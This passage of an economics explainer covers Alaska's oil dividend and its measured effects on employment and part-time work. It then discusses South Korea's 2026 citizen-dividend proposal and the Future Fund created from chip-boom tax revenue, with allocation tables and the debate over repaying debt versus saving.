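| Average difference, 1982–2014 | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 16 or over with a job | +0.1 percentage points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
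| Share working part-time | +1.8 percentage points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Weekly hours of people with jobs | −0.8 hours | −1.8 to +0.2 |

To check whether the differences in employment and part-time work could have arisen by chance, the study repeated the comparison for other states and other starting years, 1,836 times in all. About 94% of these comparisons produced a larger gap in employment than the one found for Alaska, but only 2% produced as large a gap in part-time work.

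The increase of 1.8 percentage points amounts to a 17% rise in part-time work. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people who would otherwise not have worked may have taken part-time jobs. The increase was largest among married women.

But the rise in part-time work is uncertain, because the estimate depends on which states Alaska is compared with. When Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with the same mix of states for both employment and part-time work, the increase in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer clearly different from zero, while employment rose by 3.2 points. When they compared Alaska with Washington alone, the effect on part-time work almost disappeared. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, tested the method on simulated data modelled on part-time work in Alaska and warn that seemingly minor choices can change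 the result. With only five years to match, a mix of states can also match Alaska by chance.

Alaska was also changing in other ways. Workers had finished the Trans-Alaska Pipeline five years before the first dividend, and the state had repealed its income tax two years before it. Jones and Marinescu found no effect of the tax repeal on employment, but Bibler and colleagues still advise caution about any long-run comparison.

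### Fewer willing workers, more customers

Jones and Marinescu think employment held up because residents spent their dividends locally. They support this with two calculations from earlier research.

In a study of Swedish lottery winners, a prize of $140,000 reduced employment by 2 percentage points. A lifetime of dividends is worth about $119,000 to an average Alaskan household, so the dividends should reduce employment by 1.7 points if the effect is proportional to the amount.

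A lottery winner's spending hardly affects the local economy, but Alaska's dividend can, because everyone in the state gets it. Jones and Marinescu assume that residents spend half of an average dividend of $1,495 and that 69% of that spending, or $516 per person, stays in the state. If each $100,000 of spending supports 1.9 jobs, as research on government spending suggests, the dividend adds about one job for every 100 people. Employment should then fall by 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.7.

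The measured change of +0.1 points is closer to the smaller fall, but the confidence interval includes both. The study therefore rules out a very large loss of jobs, but it doesn't prove that local spending prevented a modest one. Jones and Marinescu also found that employment fell in industries that sell outside the state and stayed about the same in those that serve local customers, as their explanation predicts. But the mixes of states they compared with Alaska matched its industries badly even before the dividend, so this finding is weak support for their explanation.

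Bibler and colleagues found signs of both effects by comparing the months after the payment in years with larger and smaller dividends. For each extra $1,000 per person, employed women worked 1.25 fewer hours a week, while the share of men with jobs rose by 1.7 percentage points. Together, these changes reduced the amount of work by 1.6% in the months after the payment, or 0.8% over the year. This estimate differs from the finding of no overall employment loss mainly because it includes hours as well as jobs. It covers only the response to a larger cheque, so it leaves out any reduction in work by people who work less all year because they expect a dividend every October.

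*Control VAR* (Pala, 2025) provides better evidence that the money reaches local businesses. In Alaska, the employment rate fell by 0.5 percentage points within two years for each extra $1,000 in dividends, but it also fell in similar states that paid no dividend. The fund's income follows the stock market, so its largest dividends came after booms, shortly before the recessions of 2001 and 2008. After removing the part of the fall that Alaska shared with those states, Pala found no clear change in the employment rate, but hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses had 1.2% more employees after a year and 1.7% more after two.

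Pala also found that slightly fewer people were working or looking for work, though this result depends on the method. All three studies found that the dividend has not caused a large fall in the number of people with jobs, but how much it reduces hours remains unclear. None of them tested a payment large enough to live on.

### Taxing profit that can leave

A country could easily copy Alaska's payments, but it would need a way to fund them. Alaska's dividend comes from investments, so increasing it doesn't raise anyone's tax rate. If a country funded its dividend through income tax, both the tax and the payment might discourage work. Local spending of the dividend might also do less to protect jobs, because a national central bank might raise interest rates if the dividend pushed up prices, whereas Alaska is too small to affect American rates.

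Norway's tax is harder to copy in industries that can choose where to build. Suppose a drug company needs one factory to make a new medicine. As in the earlier table, the factory costs 100 and brings in 150. With a 78% tax and an immediate deduction, the project is still profitable, and the company keeps 11. In a country with a 15% tax of the same kind, it keeps 42.5. An oil company will accept 11 from a Norwegian field because it can't get that oil anywhere else, but the drug company will build in the country with the lower tax, and the government with the 78% tax will collect nothing.

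Patents and software are even easier to move, as the Irish case showed. A government that taxed the profits from them at Norwegian rates would probably lose most of those profits to other countries.

Chip factories are in between, which matters for South Korea, where politicians have looked to Norway as a model. A finished chip plant is almost as hard to move as an oil platform, and when memory prices double, its owner receives a windfall much like an oil company's. A government could tax one such windfall heavily without losing the plant. But chipmakers have to keep building new plants, and they would expect the next boom to bring the same tax. Norway can license an oil field to another company if one leaves, but South Korea can't do the same with what SK hynix's engineers know.

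If the government offered chipmakers the same deductions as Norway's oil companies get, it would in effect pay 78% of the cost of each plant, or $15.6 billion of a $20 billion project. This would also be risky, because memory prices could fall by half soon afterwards.

State ownership avoids part of the problem, because a shareholder has a claim on a company's profit wherever the company reports it. Norway's fund already owns shares in companies worldwide. But Norway got its direct stakes in oilfields by keeping a share when it awarded the licences, and paid only its part of the costs. A government that buys shares in a successful chipmaker pays a price that already includes the profits investors expect, so it will earn more than an ordinary return only if the company exceeds those expectations.

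## South Korea: the citizen dividend proposal and the Future Fund

In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, policy chief to South Korea's president, proposed paying every citizen a dividend from the chip boom. In December the National Assembly instead created a Future Fund, which is expected to start with 201.5 trillion won (about $152 billion) of tax revenue. The government will save this money or spend it on programmes rather than pay it out to every citizen.

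Kim argued on Facebook that the whole country had spent fifty years building the industries behind these profits, so all citizens should get a part of them. According to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026), he pointed to Norway, which saved its oil money. He expected people who already owned productive assets to do well, while many middle-income households would gain only indirectly, for example from a stronger won. The uses he listed, according to the Taipei Times, were start-up support for young people, basic income in farming and fishing communities, help for artists and stronger pensions. The word "dividend" fits these uses only loosely, since none of them is an equal payment to everybody.

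The next day, the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1%. It recovered part of the loss after Kim explained that he meant extra revenue from existing taxes, not a new tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). The president's office called the post a personal opinion. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, since the Kospi had been setting records and a labour dispute was threatening production at Samsung.

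The clarification mattered to shareholders. Suppose a chipmaker earns 100 and owes 25 in tax. Shareholders keep 75 if the government gives citizens 10 of that 25, but only 65 if it adds a levy of 10. Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor of management, told Newspim that a citizen dividend would violate shareholders' rights. His objection is a serious one to a levy, but a weak one to spending taxes that companies already owe.

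Kim's claim about the nation's contribution is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish who should get the money. Shipbuilders and car makers also relied on public roads and schools, and all of them already pay tax. In April, Moon Geum-joo, a lawmaker in the ruling Democratic Party, had made the narrower claim that farmers and fishermen deserved a share of the chip boom because they had been hurt by trade agreements that opened markets. This is an argument for compensating people who lost from trade, as in the American case, so it supports paying farmers and fishermen rather than everyone.

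### A share for employees

Samsung's union wanted the company to remove the cap on bonuses and set aside 15% of operating profit for them. *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall* (Jo, 2026) reports that Samsung earned 57.2 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, 15% of which would have been 8.6 trillion won. That is about 52 million won for each of the 165,000 people employed by Samsung and SK hynix combined, or about 166,000 won for each person in South Korea.

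Bonuses like these go only to employees of successful companies, though the government collects income tax on them. The labour minister wanted to share the gains more widely. He called chips a "public good" and proposed talks on "social solidarity wages" as part of an effort to narrow the pay gap between large and small firms. The industry minister replied that chipmakers should reinvest their profits.

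South Korea had a version of this debate in 2011, when former prime minister Chung Un-chan proposed that large companies share profits above their annual targets with suppliers. Business groups resisted, and the plan shrank to voluntary agreements with government incentives. A fund financed by tax revenue avoids that dispute because the state already has a right to the money.

### Windfall revenue and excess revenue

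Connor (2026) reports in *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* that the president's chief of staff outlined the fund on 5 July, saying that the country should not "squander" the extra revenue. President Lee Jae Myung announced it eight days later. He promised investment in new industries, young people, the regions and education, and said this would return the gains to everyone.

In August the budget ministry distinguished between two kinds of extra revenue. Windfall revenue is the amount by which tax receipts exceed their long-term trend because of a structural change or an unusual boom. Excess revenue is the amount by which receipts exceed the government's forecast.

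Suppose tax receipts would reach 400 trillion won next year if they grew at their past rate. The ministry expects a boom and forecasts 550 trillion, and taxpayers actually pay 580 trillion. The windfall revenue is the 150 trillion between the past trend and the forecast, and the excess revenue is the 30 trillion collected above the forecast. The government can put the 150 trillion into its budget plan in advance, but it learns about the 30 trillion only during the year.

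The trend is based on the average growth of national tax revenue over the past ten years (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). If receipts later fall below the trend, the government can move money from the fund back into the general budget. The size of the windfall depends on how the ministry sets the trend. If it keeps updating the ten-year average, a long boom will raise the trend, and the same receipts will count as a smaller windfall.

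The label also affects who gets the money. By law, the government must first use the surplus from excess revenue to settle grants to local governments and education offices, then to repay debts. Windfall revenue would go into the fund before the government calculates those grants.

Local education offices have long received 20.79% of domestic tax revenue, and local governments 19.24%. The government put windfall revenue for 2027 at 158.5 trillion won. Under the old rules, about 33 trillion of that would have gone to education offices and 30 trillion to local governments.

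The government argues that the education link should end because the country has fewer children to teach. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026), South Korea had 5.91 million people aged 3 to 17 in 2025, about a third fewer than the 8.8 million it had in 2010. The government proposed a formula based on the previous year's grant, economic growth and population change, with a guarantee that the total would not fall. Part of the money could then go to nurseries, universities and adult education. Regional education superintendents wanted to keep the fixed share. Both sides have a point, since a chip boom is a poor reason to double a school budget, but a guarantee against cuts does not give schools a share of the boom.

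### What the Assembly passed

The Assembly approved the fund on 2 December as part of an 825 trillion won budget for 2027. The government had proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won in September. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) reports that another 39.2 trillion won of excess revenue from 2026 should bring the fund to 201.5 trillion.

The final version kept all four programme accounts. The amounts are from 임 (2026), *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*. The last column shows the amount per person, based on a population of about 51.7 million.

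| Future Fund in 2027 | Trillion won | Thousand won per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | 6.4 | 123 |
| Growth industries | 13.7 | 265 |
| Regions | 9.8 | 191 |
| Education and talent | 9.0 | 175 |
| Reserve | 129.2 | 2,499 |
| Remainder | 33.3 | 645 |
| Total | 201.5 | 3,897 |

The rest presumably goes to other parts of the budget. For example, the Assembly added a net 4.1 trillion won to the government's spending plan and paid for it from the fund.

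The figures also suggest that education funding is no longer tied to tax revenue, at least for this money. 임 reports a deduction of 10.8 trillion won from the 2026 excess revenue for local governments, which matches their 19.24% share, but no deduction for education offices. Some smaller deductions were still to come.

Lawmakers cut programme spending from 45.4 trillion to 39.0 trillion won, mainly by moving 11 programmes elsewhere, including a new child allowance and payments for marriages and births. Even lawmakers in the ruling party had objected to paying the allowance from the fund. One of them, Lee Yeon-hee, said the allowance would run for more than 50 years while the fund was temporary, according to iNews24. The Assembly also added five programmes, including a 1 trillion won programme to repair old school buildings.

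The Assembly also tightened its control. The government may change each main spending item by up to 20% without a vote, rather than the 30% it had proposed. On an item of 5 trillion won, that is still 1 trillion won. The limit doesn't apply when the government uses spare money in the fund to repay bonds.

### About 3.9 million won each

If the government closed the fund and divided the 201.5 trillion won equally, each resident would get about 3.9 million won, or $2,900. If it kept the money invested and paid out a 4% annual return, each would get about 156,000 won a year, or less than $120. Alaska's 2026 payment, by comparison, is $1,200.

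Even 156,000 won is too high for the fund as the Assembly designed it, because the government will spend part of the money in the first year. A 4% return on the reserve alone comes to about 100,000 won per person. If prices rise by 2% a year, about half of that return would have to stay in the fund to preserve its value. These sums are illustrations, since the law provides for no such payment.

A permanent dividend would be small. The chip windfall is very large for one year's budget, but Norway built its fund over decades and spends about 3% of it a year. South Korea plans to spend 19% of its fund on programmes in the first year.

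### Cash now

Two days before the vote, Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party's leader, revived the idea of a dividend by suggesting a "K-Bonus", paid from excess revenue when real incomes are falling and domestic demand is weak. A fiscal researcher says in Kim Bo-kyoung's *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (2026) that the government could not use its freedom to adjust the fund's spending to finance a new nationwide payment. According to *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나* (이, 2026), the Assembly could in theory pay for one from the reserve by passing a supplementary budget. Each 100,000 won per person would cost 5.2 trillion won.

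Most of the income from South Korea's boom has stayed with companies. A cash payment to everyone would have the clear advantage of moving some of it to restaurants and shops within weeks. Hotels and restaurants had been losing jobs, so they could probably find staff. But unemployment was low and inflation was rising, so part of the money would go into higher prices. A brief rise in sales would also give restaurant owners little reason to hire permanent staff.

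### Young people and permanent promises

Programmes for young people can give each person more because they cover fewer people. The July outline promised people in their twenties and thirties help with housing, start-ups and finding work. Housing support makes it easier to live on a low wage, but it doesn't give companies a reason to hire beginners. Subsidies for training and first jobs address the fall in youth employment more directly, since the earlier case traced part of it to companies ending their regular graduate intakes.

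The September plan gave over 7 trillion won to cash and other direct support, 1.6 trillion more than to AI, according to *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* (임 and 이, 2026). This support included the child allowance, a savings scheme for young people and rural basic income, which was on Kim Yong-beom's list of uses.

KDI, the state-run research institute, has warned against permanent spending before the revenue proves lasting. The Assembly's budget office expects above-trend revenue of 167.8 trillion won in 2027 and more in 2028, but none in 2029 or 2030. If new money stopped, the reserve could pay for programmes at their 2027 level for a little over three years if it were used for nothing else. It would probably run out sooner, because it is also supposed to cover shortfalls in the general budget.

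Moving the child allowance out of the fund answers the objection about a temporary fund, but not KDI's objection. Parents will expect the same payment in 2030, and the government will have to pay for it from the general budget, using ordinary taxes. Lawmakers also added money for childcare and other allowances that need funding every year. Total spending will be 13.3% higher in 2027 than in the original 2026 budget.

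### Repay the debt or save the money?

The People Power Party, the main opposition, wanted the government to repay debt instead. South Korea will still borrow in 2027, though 17.5 trillion won less than it first planned. Government debt should reach 1,509.5 trillion won, or 48.0% of GDP (박, 2026, *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충*). Using the whole reserve to repay debt would lower the ratio to about 44%.

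Several economists said it makes no sense for the government to borrow while building up savings. Hwang Seong-hyeon of Incheon National University called this the fund's fundamental problem. Whether the government loses money this way depends on what the fund earns. If the government pays 3% on its bonds and the fund earns 4%, the government gains about 1.3 trillion won a year by saving instead of repaying debt. If the fund earns 2%, the government loses the same amount. Earning more than the bond rate usually requires risky assets, and Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University said the government was in effect borrowing to buy shares.

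Repaying debt guarantees a saving on interest and makes the money harder for politicians to spend. A reserve is easier to use in a slump, when borrowing may be expensive, but a government holding 129 trillion won will also face constant requests to spend it. Ireland partly addresses this by barring withdrawals from its fund before 2041. South Korea's fund can pay out from its first year, so the case for repaying debt is stronger than it would be under a stricter rule.

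### Back into chips

The largest programme account is for growth industries. In July the government said the fund would support three "megaprojects" in chips, AI data centres and physical AI, which includes robots. One includes a chip manufacturing cluster in the south-western city of Gwangju. The ministry also named seven other fields, including small nuclear reactors, quantum technology, aerospace and supplies of advanced materials.

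Critics of Kim Yong-beom's proposal said that chipmakers needed their profits for investment. Park Su-young, an opposition lawmaker, asked how companies would fund investment if they gave the money to unions and the public. But the Bank of Korea expects chipmakers to hold most of their gains from the boom as cash, so they don't seem short of money now. Public investment adds most where companies would not invest on their own, such as in basic research or power lines.

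A new chip cluster in Gwangju would spread some of the gains to another region, but many of the jobs would last only as long as construction, as at Australia's mines. The cluster would not reduce the country's dependence on chips. If memory prices fell by half, chipmakers would pay less tax, the fund would receive less and its chip projects would lose value, all at about the same time.

Some of the other fields could reduce that risk, though fusion and quantum technology are unlikely to employ many people soon. Materials and components look more promising for jobs. South Korea's chipmakers import much of what they need, so local suppliers that replaced imports would create work even if chip output stayed the same, though they would still depend on the same chipmakers. To protect the budget from a chip slump, the reserve would have to hold assets that keep their value when chip prices fall.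 Shares in Samsung and SK hynix would lose value.
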